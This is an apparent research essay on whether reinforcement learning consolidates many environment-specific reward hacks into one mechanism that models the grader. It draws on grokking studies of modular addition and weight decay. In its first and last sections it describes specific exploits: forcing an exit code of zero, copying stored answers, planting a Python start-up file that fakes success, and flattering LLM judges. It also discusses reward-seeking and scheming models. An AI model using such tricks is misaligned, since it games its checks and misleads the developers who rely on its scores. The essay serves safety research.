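# Whether many environment-specific exploits merge into one mechanism that models the grader

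## What would have to happen for many exploits to become one mechanism

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, receives a score for each attempt, and changes so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Developers of large language models use it after a long initial phase of training on text, mainly to make the models better at programming, mathematics and using software tools. Some scoring methods are flawed and can give a wrong answer, or no answer at all, the same score as a right one. A model that trains on many flawed tasks might learn a separate trick for each, or it might learn a single ability to work out what any scorer checks and aim at that. Small neural networks sometimes replace memorised answers with a general rule late in training, which researchers call grokking. It is an open question whether long reinforcement learning similarly replaces a collection of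 tricks with one general ability.

Unlike a trick that works on only one test program, an ability to work out what scorers check would carry over from training to tests that the developer has not written yet, including tests of whether the model is safe to release.

### How a score changes a model

An environment is a training task together with its grader, the program or model that scores attempts at the task. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), sorts graders by where their judgements come from. Some are reward models, networks that learned from human comparisons to predict which of two answers people prefer. Others are language models that act as judges. For code and mathematics, developers often use a program, such as a set of unit tests that run the submitted code on small cases.

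In a typical set-up, the model makes several attempts at one task, the grader scores each one, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it computes. This makes the text of the better attempts more probable and the text of the worse ones less so. The score covers the whole attempt. If a good attempt contains a page of reasoning, an edit to a test file and a working function, all three become more likely, whichever of them earned the points. Over many rounds, the effects of chance tend to average out, and the model does more of whatever regularly preceded a high score.

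Wang and colleagues write the usual goal of training against a reward model as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where x is a prompt, y the model's answer, r the grader's score and π the model in training. The second term is the KL penalty, a charge for moving the model's output probabilities away from those of a reference model, and β sets the size of the charge. Both terms depend only on which answers the model gives and how often. Two networks that give the same answers for different internal reasons therefore come out equal. If training does prefer one kind of internal machinery, the preference has to come from somewhere else, such as a rule that keeps weights small, or the ease with which the algorithm finds one solution before another.

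A circuit is the part of a network's weights and activations that carries out one identifiable computation. Activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes from a particular input. Different circuits can produce identical behaviour on every training task and differ only on a new one.

Exploits, which are ways to score well without doing the task as intended, predate language models. OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the route, and the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and collect a high score without finishing the course. The agent didn't need to represent a scorer to learn this, because circling had been followed by points. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that language models also found loopholes in four controlled test environments.

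### Three environments and three end states

Suppose a developer trains one model in three coding environments. In the exit-code environment, the grader runs a test program and checks only its exit code, the number a program returns to the operating system when it ends. Zero conventionally means success. In the stored-answer environment, the model's code writes an output file, and the grader compares it with a correct answer stored on the same machine. In the rubric environment, a language model reads the submission and awards points against a written list of criteria.

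All three can be exploited. A submission can exit the test program with code zero before any test has run, find the stored answer and copy it, or fill its comments with remarks for the judge. Such remarks are common enough that *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) lists flattery of the grader, along with hard-coded test cases, among the cheats its own judge should look for.

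A model could learn three environment-specific exploits from this training. A test script in the folder would trigger the early exit, a request for an output file would trigger a search for the answer, and a rubric would trigger the flattery. Each exploit would have its own circuit and would fail when the grader differed. The blog post *Physics of RL* describes the extreme case as a look-up table with a good action for every training environment.

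A universal exploit is one fixed trick that works in many environments without any reasoning about what each grader checks. For example, the model might learn to plant a start-up file that makes every Python program on the machine exit immediately and report success. If the comparison with the stored answer also runs as a Python script on that machine, the same file defeats both graders. The file doesn't affect the rubric, but a fixed routine could also add a paragraph praising the judge to every submission, whether or not it is needed.

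A grader-modelling mechanism is internal machinery that infers what the present grader checks and chooses actions to satisfy it. Here the same machinery would operate in all three environments. It would estimate what raises the score from whatever clues the task offers, then use that estimate to steer the rest of the network. The actions would still differ between environments.

Consolidation occurs when one mechanism that models the grader replaces many environment-specific exploits during training. A model that reasoned about graders from the start of reinforcement learning, and never had separate exploits, would end up with the same mechanism without consolidation.

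The end states give different predictions when something about the grading changes. The table adds honest work for comparison.

| What the model has learned | The exit-code grader now counts passed tests | A new environment scores running time | The model comes to believe that tests no longer affect its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment-specific exploits | Still forces an exit code of zero and scores badly | No exploit, or an old one out of place | Still forces an exit code of zero |
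| A universal exploit | Repeats the trick, which works only if the new check shares the flaw | Repeats the trick, with the same condition | Repeats the trick |
| A grader-modelling mechanism | Looks for a way to raise the count | Looks for a way to lower the measured time | Drops the trick and turns to whatever it believes counts |
| Honest work | Writes correct code | Writes correct code, and fast code if the task asks for it | Writes correct code |

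Success against an unfamiliar grader is weak evidence that a model has a grader-modelling mechanism, because a universal exploit can also succeed. Failure is ambiguous too, because a model may correctly infer what a grader checks but lack the skill to fake it. A cleaner test is to change what the model believes about the grader while keeping the environment the same. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a paper from Apollo Research and OpenAI, does this by training a model further on invented documents that describe what a grader rewards, then measuring whether its behaviour follows. Because the model may conclude that users share the grader's preference and comply for their sake, the documents describe the user or developer as having the opposite preference.

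Even a clean behavioural result of this sort would not show consolidation directly, because consolidation is a claim about circuits. If researchers could find and disable the circuit behind the early exit, a model with separate exploits would still copy stored answers and flatter judges. If one grader-modelling mechanism produced all three exploits, disabling it should disrupt them all and leave ordinary coding skill largely intact. During consolidation, the old circuits would weaken while the exploits kept working. No published experiment appears to have tracked this shift from separate circuits to a shared mechanism in a language model.

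### Reward hacking and reward-seeking

Reward hacking, according to Wang and colleagues, is behaviour that occurs when training shifts a model towards answers that maximise the grader's score but do worse at what the developers actually wanted. A model is reward-seeking when its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues define this as a matter of degree, and they count a model as reward-seeking only to the extent that it represents the grader or some other part of the oversight process. "Belief" here need only mean information, in the prompt or in the weights, that affects what the model does.

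Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the blog post that accompanies the paper, that reward hacking and reward-seeking can occur separately. A model can reward hack from a narrow habit, such as putting a "skip this test" marker on every difficult test, without ever reasoning about rewards. A reward-seeker that faces a sound grader will do honest work because that is what scores. The blog post also gives an example of a model's behavior depending on information about the grader. A late training checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 was asked for a random odd number, next to a stray block of data about a grader that rewards even ones, and it answered 4.

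*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) provides some evidence that a model can be able to represent its evaluator without exploiting it. The paper measures that ability separately from whether the model carries out exploits. In three families of models with seven to eight billion parameters, the instruction-tuned versions scored higher on evaluator modelling than the base versions (0.74 against 0.62 for Qwen, 0.68 against 0.60 for OLMo, and 0.82 against 0.65 for Llama 3). Safety behaviour could partly keep that ability from showing up as hacking. In one of the paper's environments, visible hacking appeared only in models that also showed a measurable signal of evaluator modelling. So the ability may often precede the behaviour, but this order might not hold in an environment with an easier exploit that a model could stumble on, as the boat did.

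Reward-seeking also doesn't prove that a model has a single mechanism. A model could have one belief-sensitive routine for test scripts and a largely separate one for human-like judges. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a given kind of input, and note that a model might follow rules of thumb about user satisfaction in ordinary chat but reason about graders on tasks that resemble its training. Exploits could likewise merge completely within coding but not elsewhere.

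### What consolidation requires

Several writers have proposed that training on diverse tasks produces models that aim at graders in general. In *Without specific countermeasures* (2022), Cotra argued that a sufficiently capable model would "play the training game", making its behaviour look as good as possible to its evaluators even where that meant knowingly disregarding their intent. She thought more varied training would remove particular bad habits and change the game the model plays, but would not stop it from playing. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. Wang and colleagues go further and describe shortcut training as a source of a transferable strategy in which the model treats the evaluator as an object separate from the task.

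These proposals concern where training ends up. For a set of existing exploits to give way to one mechanism, five things have to hold.

1. The general mechanism has to get started. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already does now and then, which is why the starting probability of reward-seeking reasoning is one of the main quantities in *Physics of RL*. Language models are better placed here than the boat agent was, since they have read about tests, graders and reinforcement learning itself. Højmark and colleagues expect rising awareness of this kind to make reward-seeking easier to discover even if the amount of training stays fixed.

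2. It has to beat honest work, which is the other general solution. Cotra holds that honesty can at best tie on reward, and only if training contains no situation in which the model could realise that deceit pays. Her comparison leaves out the cost of the machinery. Many graders yield only to a correct solution, so a grader-modelling model needs the skills of an honest one and the means to infer the grader on top. Where flaws are rare, honest work with a few learned exceptions may be the cheaper arrangement. Where tasks are too hard for the model to solve, honest work earns nothing and this rival drops out.

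3. It has to cost less than the exploits it replaces. One measure of cost is circuit efficiency, how strong an output a circuit produces for a given size of its weights. A grader-modelling mechanism is expensive to build, but the network builds it once, while separate exploits add up. There may then be a critical number of environments above which the general mechanism wins. The saving is smaller than it looks, because knowing that the exit code counts does not forge an exit code. A commenter on *Physics of RL* raised this objection: if reward-seeking is "basically parasitic on local skill", a model does better to develop the local skill further.

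4. Training has to favour lower cost or better transfer. Cost matters directly under weight decay, a rule that shrinks all weights a little at each step, so that large weights must earn their keep. Transfer is how far learning in one environment changes behaviour in another. With good transfer, practice in the exit-code environment also strengthens grader-modelling in the rubric environment, while an exploit that fits only one environment gains from that environment alone. The score itself gives little help once the old exploits earn full marks, since it then ranks a forged pass and a reasoned one equally.

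5. Training has to last long enough. If separate exploits come first, their replacement begins when they already work, at a stage when scores may have stopped rising and the developer has little reason to continue. Repairs could shorten the wait. When a developer closes the hole in the exit-code grader, the exploit for that hole dies and a grader-modelling mechanism survives, so a changing set of environments might do some of the work that a very long run on a fixed set would otherwise have to do.

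## How small networks replace memorised answers with a rule

The clearest known case of a network replacing many separate answers with one mechanism comes from modular addition. In a common version of the task, the network receives two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and must output their sum, less 113 if the sum reaches 113. The sum wraps around like the hours on a clock, so 100 plus 50 gives 37. There are 113 × 113, or 12,769, possible questions. A network can either memorise the answers to its training questions or learn how to do the addition.

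In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of the questions and kept the rest for testing. Large language models are also transformers, but with many layers. The small network soon answered every training question correctly but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training questions, its accuracy on unseen questions rose to nearly 100 per cent. Power and colleagues had first reported late jumps of this kind in 2022. Nanda's group added an account of what the network computed before and after the jump.

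### What the network computes before and after the jump

In the finished network, the input layer turns a number a into the cosine and sine of an angle wₖa. Here wₖ = 2πk/113, and the whole number k, the frequency, sets how fast the angle turns as a grows. This places the numbers around a circle. The middle of the network combines the two angles, A = wₖa and B = wₖb, using the identity

$$\cos(A+B) = \cos A\,\cos B - \sin A\,\sin B$$

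and a matching one for the sine, which amounts to turning by a and then by b. The output layer gives every candidate answer c a logit, the raw score that a network converts into a probability:

$$\text{logit}(c) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

Each αₖ is a fixed multiplier. When c is the right answer, every cosine equals 1. With a single frequency, the cosine for some wrong answer would always reach about 0.998, almost as high as for the right one. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and a wrong answer whose cosine is close to 1 at one of them has lower cosines at others.

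Nanda and colleagues tested this account by deleting parts of the network's logits. Deleting any one of the five frequencies raised the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, significantly. Deleting everything except the five cut the loss by 70 per cent, so the remains of other computations were slightly harming the answers.

The researchers also ran the same deletions on saved copies of the network from earlier in training. At the start, removing the five frequencies barely affected its performance on the training questions, because the network was answering them from memory. Later, its answers to those questions came to depend on the five frequencies. The researchers used this change to divide training into three phases.

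| Epochs | Training questions | Unseen questions | Inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400: memorisation | Become right | Wrong | Stores answers and makes no use of the five frequencies |
| 1,400 to 9,400: circuit formation | Stay right | Still wrong | Builds the addition circuit while the weights shrink |
| 9,400 to 14,000: cleanup | Stay right | Become right | Loses the memorised answers while the weights shrink sharply |

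The addition circuit had been growing for about 8,000 epochs while accuracy on both sets of questions barely moved. Accuracy on unseen questions rose only when the memorised answers, which produce wrong outputs there, weakened. The researchers could date the change correctly only because they had already decoded the finished circuit and knew which frequencies to delete. Judging by test scores alone, they would have dated it thousands of epochs too late. Tracking a similar change in a language model would first require finding the circuit that takes over.

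*Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) describes the same algorithm in a recurrent network, which reads its input one item at a time and has no attention layers. Modular multiplication seemed to be an exception, because networks that had learned it appeared to use all the frequencies at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this appearance to an analysis method suited to addition. Modulo a prime, every number except zero is a power of one fixed number, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. A transformer trained on multiplication turned out to add exponents in this way, and its circuit looked simple once the analysis used them. A general mechanism can therefore look messy when researchers analyse it in the wrong terms.

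### Why a rule can cost less than stored answers

The decoded circuit doesn't explain why training should prefer it. Both solutions answer every training question correctly. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, put the preference down to the size of the weights. The loss in their experiments has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{x-ent}} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

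The first part, cross-entropy, falls as the network assigns more probability to correct answers. It keeps falling after every training answer is right, for example when a probability of 0.99 becomes 0.999. The network needs larger logits to gain that extra confidence, which usually requires larger weights. The second part, weight decay, penalises the overall size of the weights θ, called the parameter norm, and the constant α sets the strength of the penalty.

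Suppose a network contains a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit, and both give correct training answers. If the generalising circuit is more efficient, meaning it produces larger logits for the same parameter norm, training can lower the loss by strengthening it and shrinking the memorising circuit, even though no training answer changes.

Memorising becomes less efficient as the training set grows. A network that has only memorised will probably get a new question wrong, and it needs extra weight to store the answer. A network that already answers the question correctly by a rule needs no extra weight. Memorising takes less weight than the rule for a handful of questions, but at some point the two need the same amount. The paper calls this point the critical dataset size. It predicts that grokking will occur when the training set is well above this size and that the memorised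 answers will stay when it is well below.

On this account, grokking needs three conditions. The task must allow both a memorising and a generalising solution, the generalising one must be more efficient, and the network must learn it more slowly. Varma and colleagues simulated this with two fixed look-up tables standing in for the two solutions, and training adjusted only the tables' strengths. When the general table was twice as efficient as the memorising one but much slower to learn, the simulation grokked. When the general table was less efficient, its strength never grew. When both tables learned at equal speed, performance on unseen cases improved from the start, with no late jump. Varma and colleagues present the simulation as showing that the three conditions are sufficient, but do not claim that it predicts how real networks behave.

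Slow learning accounts only for the delay. Without it the network would reach the same general solution directly, with no stored answers to replace.

### Four tests of the explanation

Varma and colleagues derived four predictions from this account and tested them on one-layer transformers, mostly with addition modulo 113.

The researchers first compared how much parameter norm memorising networks and rule-using networks needed to produce a given logit. They gave the training questions random answers to get networks that could only memorise, since this left no rule to find. They got networks that used only the rule by training on large datasets and keeping runs in which over 95 per cent of the logits' size came from the trigonometric pattern that the addition circuit produces. They then varied the dataset size, the weight decay and the random starting weights. The memorising networks needed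 more parameter norm as the dataset grew, while the rule-using networks needed the same amount at every size.

The comparison is good evidence about the direction of the effect and weaker evidence about the point at which memorising and the rule are equally efficient. In real sums, a + b equals b + a, so a network can use one stored answer for two questions. Random answers lack this regularity, so memorising real sums may be more efficient than the random-answer networks suggest. Efficiency also varied a lot with the starting weights, and some memorising networks were more efficient than those with the rule.

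Two further predictions concerned ungrokking, in which a network loses a rule it has learned. If the circuit that needs smaller weights survives, this should happen when the training data shrink below the critical size. The researchers took networks that had learned the rule from all the questions and continued training them on a small subset. As the researchers reduced the subset, final accuracy on the other questions dropped abruptly from very high to near zero, while accuracy on the subset stayed perfect. Every remaining question still had its correct answer, so nothing in the new training contradicted the rule, but the rule needed larger weights than memorising so few answers did.

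The strength of weight decay should not affect the dataset size at which this drop occurs, because stronger decay increases the penalty on both circuits without changing which one has the smaller penalty. The accuracy curves for different weight decay settings did overlap almost exactly. Ungrokking also appeared on many other tasks, and for most of them the drop again came at the same dataset size regardless of weight decay.

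The last prediction was less firm. Near the critical dataset size the two circuits are about equally efficient, so a network might end up with a mixture of both and only middling accuracy on unseen questions. The researchers call this semi-grokking, which their theory permits but doesn't require. They trained 200 networks, ten at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 questions. At least six showed clear semi-grokking at the end of training, including one that finished at 83 per cent accuracy. Many others had middling accuracy for a time before it changed. One network trained on 1,532 questions stayed near 55 per cent for about ten million epochs, then its parameter norm suddenly fell and its accuracy reached 100 per cent. The researchers suspect that training found a series of general circuits, each more efficient and slower to learn than the one before.

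Six in 200 is weak evidence, though the long plateaus support it. They also show how slowly a rule can replace memorised answers when it is only slightly more efficient. Power and colleagues had already found that the time to grok rises faster than exponentially as the dataset shrinks. Training can therefore stop before a general solution appears, even when that solution is more efficient.

### Where the explanation runs out

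The critical dataset size also depends on a network's history, because keeping part of a rule can take less data than learning it. One network trained from scratch reached about 70 per cent accuracy on unseen questions with roughly 2,000 training questions. Networks that had already learned the rule and then lost part of it had the same accuracy with only 800 to 1,000. For this reason, Varma and colleagues call the critical size "an oversimplified concept".

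The authors say the biggest limitation of their account is that it relies on weight decay, because other researchers had seen grokking without any. They conclude that the explanation is incomplete but think it is still part of the truth. They suggest that some other effect of training also favours general circuits, and that the speed of the change depends on both effects together.

Another limit, which matters more for large models, is that a sharp switch requires a gap between general circuits, which are efficient but slow to learn, and memorising circuits, which are inefficient but quick to learn, with no circuits in between. Modular addition seems to have that structure. The researchers expect realistic tasks to involve many families of circuits with a wide range of speeds and efficiencies, in which case a network might improve gradually and never show a jump. All these experiments also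 supply the correct answer to every training question, whereas reinforcement learning only scores what the model tries.

Transformers have also shown the reverse change, from a general ability to stored answers. Varma and colleagues cite work by Singh and colleagues on in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from its prompt. Stored knowledge later replaced that ability in models trained without weight decay, but the ability remained strong when weight decay was used. Varma and colleagues suspect that circuit efficiency explains this too, but they did not test it.

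### When the rule needs stored facts

Adding on a clock face requires knowing only the rule, but many other tasks combine a rule with facts. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) studied two such tasks by training an eight-layer transformer from scratch on invented facts.

In the composition task, the network learns single facts and has to chain them. From "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964" it should conclude that Barack's wife was born in 1964. In the comparison task, it learns attributes, such as two people's ages, and has to work out how they relate. Training included all the single facts and a sample of the conclusions that follow from most of them. The researchers held back two sets of conclusions for testing, one combining facts that had been used for other conclusions in training and one combining only facts that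 the network had seen on their own.

On the composition task, the network mastered its training data after about 14,000 steps, but its accuracy on the more familiar test set had not yet passed 9.2 per cent. Training for around 50 times as long raised that accuracy to nearly 100 per cent. On facts the network had only seen alone, accuracy was still zero after two million steps. On the comparison task, the network also learned a rule long after mastering its training data, but that rule worked on facts it had only seen alone.

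To find out why, the researchers traced the circuits by swapping the activations at one point in the network for those from a slightly different question and checking whether the answer changed. In composition tasks, the lower layers look up the first fact and pass on the connecting person, here Michelle. The upper layers then look up the second fact. Information in a transformer flows only upwards through the layers, so any fact used as a second step needs its own copy in the upper layers. Training does not encourage the network to store that copy unless the fact appears as a second step in some training conclusion. The network therefore has the rule but lacks some of the facts it needs in the upper layers. In comparison tasks, the lower layers look up both facts at once and the upper layers only compare them, so one store is enough, and it also holds the facts learned alone. Composition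 extended better to new facts when the researchers made layers share weights.

The change resembled the one in modular addition. The lower layers already represented the connecting person when training accuracy levelled off, but that representation had little influence on the answer. Its influence grew considerably over the following training steps, as the network kept this first half and built the missing second half on top of it.

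The results also complicate the idea of a critical dataset size. When the researchers added more people and objects but kept the ratio of conclusions to single facts fixed, generalisation still lagged behind training by about as much as before. Raising the ratio sped up generalisation. At 18 training conclusions per fact, the network reached 96.7 per cent on the more familiar test set before it had finished learning the training data. Wang, Yue and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends on the distribution of the data rather than its size.

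This is consistent with the argument about how much each solution has to store. With nine training conclusions per fact, a memorising network stores ten items for every fact, counting the fact itself. A network with the composition rule stores at most two copies of the fact, one in the lower layers and one in the upper. Adding more people increases both totals in the same proportion, so the ratio between them stays the same. In modular addition, the rule takes a fixed amount of storage, so each extra question adds only to what a memorising network has to store. The comparison therefore depends on how many examples share each item that the general solution has to store. The same applies to exploits, where a new environment might add to what the general mechanism has to store as well as to the number of separate tricks.

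### How much weight decay grokking needs

Verma (2026), in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, trained 210 four-layer transformers on addition modulo 97 with different amounts of weight decay. Below a weight decay of about 0.016, networks almost always kept their memorised answers. Between 0.1 and 2.0, about 90 to 100 per cent of them grokked, and the time this took fell from 1,090 epochs to 83 as weight decay rose. At 10, the attention heads, which move information between positions in the input, all collapsed into the same pattern, and the network learned nothing useful.

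A threshold for weight decay need not conflict with the ungrokking result, in which the strength of weight decay made no difference, because the two experiments measured different things. Varma's group looked at where training ends up, while Verma counted the networks that had grokked by a fixed deadline. Verma argues that weaker weight decay shrinks the weights more slowly, so a longer run should lower the threshold. Verma's calculation of the threshold depends on a constant fitted to individual runs, and for two of the five starting points it gave a value outside the measured range. The explanation roughly fits the results, but the calculation is too imprecise to predict how long another network would take to grok.

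The useful range of settings also shifts from one network to another:

- Verma measured thresholds from 0.008 to 0.051 across different architectures and groups of tasks. A weight decay of 1.0 worked well for a network with 0.8 million weights, but one with 85 million collapsed.
- Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, found a best value of 5.0 for a transformer and 0.001 for a simpler network that used a different training algorithm, although they ran only three starting points per setting.
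- A very small network, with 12,000 weights, grokked addition modulo 10 in 20 per cent of runs without weight decay, 27 per cent at 0.01, 90 per cent at 0.1 and none at 1.0, according to *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026).

These results make it hard to classify tasks by whether a network will grok them, because the same task can produce either outcome depending on the training settings. Verma also mentions work by Ali (2026) on composition tasks, where it matters when during training weight decay is applied. Ali did not see this effect in modular arithmetic.

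A network can also lose the rule after learning it. Verma continued 20 runs to 20,000 epochs, and 16 of them kept their accuracy on unseen questions. In one of the other four, accuracy fell back to 46 per cent even though the training data had not changed.

### Grokking without weight decay

Nanda's group found that their networks did not grok without regularisation, meaning any pressure towards simpler solutions, such as weight decay. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) traced failures of this kind to rounding errors.

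Once a network gets every training answer right, the easiest way to reduce its loss is to multiply all its logits by a growing factor, which makes it more confident without changing any answer. To turn logits into probabilities, the computer raises e to the power of each one and adds up the results. Eventually the term for the correct answer is so large that rounding removes the others from the sum. In 32-bit arithmetic, this happens when each of the others is less than about one ten-millionth of its size. The computed loss is then exactly zero, the correct answer no longer produces a training signal, and progress towards the rule stops.

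The researchers replaced the exponential with a function that grows only linearly, which keeps the numbers in range. Networks that had been stuck at chance then grokked without weight decay, while the total size of their weights rose substantially. In a separate experiment, they removed the part of each training step that only scales up the logits. The networks then generalised quickly, without a long period of memorising answers first.

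So a rule can replace memorised answers without the weights shrinking. This doesn't rule out the efficiency explanation, because a circuit can give more output for its size even while the whole network grows. In the earlier experiments, weight decay may have helped partly by holding the logits down so that learning could continue. It now looks like one of several ways to get the same result. *How to Tame Grokking* (2026) reports that a penalty on the geometry of a network's internal representations brings on grokking sooner than the best of five weight-decay settings. Verma cites a transformer by Yıldırım (2026) that avoids the delay without weight decay because its attention is fixed to be uniform.

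A mathematical model suggests what drives the change when nothing penalises the weights. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, consider a network that sorts examples into two classes. One input feature always gives the right class but is very faint, with strength ε. Many other features are pure noise, though in a limited training set some of them match the labels by luck. The network fits the noise quickly. Its reliance on the real feature, θ, changes at the rate

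$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = 2\varepsilon h\,\theta - 2\lambda\theta$$

where λ is the weight decay and h measures how much of the training labels the network has yet to explain. Because ε is small, θ grows slowly, and the network can score well on its training data long before it does well on new cases. None of this requires weight decay. In this model weight decay pulls directly against the real feature, and too much of it prevents grokking altogether.

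When there are nearly as many noise features as training examples, the network's weights on the noise fade slowly after it has learned the real feature. Until they fade, they limit its accuracy on new cases, much as leftover memorised answers did in modular addition.

Growth in θ depends on h, the remaining error. With fewer noise features than training examples, the noise can't fit every label, and the remaining error keeps strengthening the real feature. With more noise features than examples, the noise can fit every label exactly, which leaves no error to strengthen a faint real feature. In Gning and Dohmatob's analysis, accuracy on new cases then ends at chance. A model whose separate exploits already earn full marks is in a similar position.

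## Whether a model of the grader costs less than a set of exploits

In modular addition, a network replaces memorised answers with the general rule when the rule needs smaller weights. In theory, the same comparison applies to a model of the grader and a set of exploits. Nobody appears to have measured how large the weights for an exploit are in a language model, so the formula and numbers below are illustrative, not published results. They show which quantities would determine whether a model of the grader replaces the exploits.

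### The crossover between separate exploits and a grader model

Suppose a model trains in N environments with flawed graders, and each separate exploit costs c. The full set costs Nc. A grader-modelling mechanism has a fixed cost C, for the machinery that works out what a grader checks. It also costs a in each environment, for reading that particular grader and acting on what it checks. Its total is C + aN, and the two totals are equal at

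$$N^* = \frac{C}{c-a}$$

N* is the number of environments above which the grader-modelling mechanism needs fewer resources than separate exploits. It exists only if a, the resources needed to handle one more grader, is less than c, the resources needed for one more exploit. Otherwise, separate exploits need fewer resources however many environments there are.

"Cost" here means the sum of squared weights, which weight decay penalises. When circuits use separate weights, their sums add up, so the total for N unrelated exploits of equal size is N times the sum for one.

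| Case | c | C | a | N* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1 | 60 | 0.4 | 100 |
| Each grader costs nearly as much to handle as a separate exploit | 1 | 60 | 0.9 | 600 |
| Pretraining has already taught the model about graders | 1 | 6 | 0.4 | 10 |

In the starting case, the exploits and the grader model each require 100 units at 100 environments. At 200 environments, the exploits require 200 units and the grader model requires 140. Raising *a* to 0.9 cuts the saving per environment from 0.6 to 0.1, so it takes six times as many environments to offset the machinery. In the last case, the model has read about tests and graders during pretraining, and reinforcement learning only has to connect that knowledge to its actions.

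Pretraining probably makes the exploits easier to learn too. A model that already knows how to end a Python program early only has to learn to do so when it sees a test script. If this halved both c and a while C stayed at 6, N* would be 20.

The value of *a* depends partly on what the model can see. When the prompt includes the test script, the model can read what the script checks, so its weights don't have to store this. Evan Hubinger, in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), draws a similar distinction between weights and activations. A model that uses its general knowledge to work out what training rewards does more computation on each task, but it holds the answer only in its activations. When the grader is hidden and hard to guess, the model has to learn from its scores what the grader checks. Storing that in its weights could take about as much space as storing the exploit,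 which would put *a* close to *c*.

### Universal exploits

Now suppose that five universal exploits, costing 4 each, are together enough to defeat every grader. They cost 20 in total, whatever the number of environments. A grader model with C = 60 costs more than that even before adding the cost of reading any graders, so the universal exploits cost less at every N. The lowest-cost option is therefore separate exploits below 20 environments and universal exploits above.

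The grader model compares slightly better if the AI model learned about graders in pretraining. With C = 6 and a = 0.4, the grader model has the lowest total of the three options from 10 to 35 environments. At 35, its total reaches 20, the same as that of the universal exploits, which again have the lowest total beyond that point.

This result depends on the five tricks working in every environment. If all five fail in a share u of the N environments, and each of those environments needs its own exploit at a cost of 1, the total cost of the exploits becomes 20 + uN. A grader model with C = 60 and a = 0.4 can then cost less than the exploits only if u is above 0.4. If the tricks fail in half of the environments, the grader model costs less when there are more than 400 environments.

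Language models trained in deliberately exploitable environments do find tricks that work in many of them, so a set of reusable tricks is a realistic alternative to modelling the grader. But one repair to the way a developer runs Python could stop the start-up-file trick in hundreds of environments at once, while a language model that had learned to model the grader would only need to read the repaired graders. Repeated repairs therefore favour grader modelling more than a large number of unchanging environments does.

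### Shared parts and partly general circuits

The formula assumes that exploits have nothing in common, but copying a stored answer and editing a test script both require the model to find the files that the grader uses. If the exploits share machinery that requires S, and each one adds only s, the crossover moves to (C − S)/(s − a). With S = 10 and s = 0.5, the starting case needs 500 environments instead of 100. If s falls to 0.4, the grader model never requires less than the exploits. However, the grader model could use the same file-finding machinery, which would reduce what it requires and bring the crossover back down.

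Training might also produce many partly general circuits, each covering more than one environment but not all graders. One circuit might exploit every grader that reads an exit code, and another every language model that judges by a rubric. Together, these circuits could cover most of the environments without any general ability to work out what a new grader checks.

Nim gives a small example of a partly general solution. In a simple version, two players take turns removing one, two or three objects from a pile, and whoever takes the last object wins. The winning rule is to leave a multiple of four. A coarser rule, to leave an even number, is sometimes right. Villani, Daniels and colleagues, in *Installing and Obstructing Heuristics*, used Nim to study language models because the best strategy and its coarser versions are known exactly. They could see a model's performance level off at a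 coarser rule during training. By changing the order of the training examples, they could implant such a rule or get the model to avoid it.

In Nim, a player using the correct rule can beat one using the coarse rule, so a model at the plateau can still score higher. An exploit that already works on every grader of its kind leaves no such room for improvement. A model could therefore learn a handful of circuits, one for each common type of grader, and gain little by learning more.

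### Whether the old exploits disappear

Even if a grader-modelling mechanism is cheaper, the old exploits may not vanish. Varma and colleagues analysed this in the simulation with two look-up tables. They assumed that running a circuit at strength w takes a parameter norm of

$$w^{1/\kappa} P$$

where P is the norm at strength 1 and κ describes how fast the output grows as the weights grow. Depending on κ, the best solution either drops the less efficient circuit or keeps it at reduced strength.

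Weight decay penalises the square of a circuit's norm, which grows as the circuit's strength w to the power 2/κ. If κ is above 2, doubling a circuit's strength less than doubles its penalty, so the total penalty is lowest when one circuit has all the strength. Below 2, the penalty more than doubles, and the total is lowest when the circuits split the work. For example, if κ = 1 and a general circuit needs half the norm of the memorising one for the same output, the memorising circuit would still supply a fifth of the output.

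In a plain network with κ layers, multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c^κ. Deep networks should therefore tend to keep only one circuit, although a simple exploit may use just a few of the layers.

An exploit could also survive because it saves time, or even replace the reasoning that produced it. *Scheming AIs* (2023), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, is about models that do well in training to gain power later. In a footnote, Carlsmith suggests that such a model might store the conclusion "do well in training" instead of working it out each time. The stored conclusion would need its own weights. Once it was producing good behaviour, training might fix it in place and remove the goals that had led to it.

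Something similar could happen to exploits. Suppose a model reasons that a grader checks only the exit code and then forces an exit code of zero. Training reinforces both the reasoning and the action. After enough repetitions, the test script alone may trigger that action, and the reasoning would no longer add to the score. The general mechanism would then have turned into a separate exploit, the reverse of consolidation. New or repaired graders would make this less likely.

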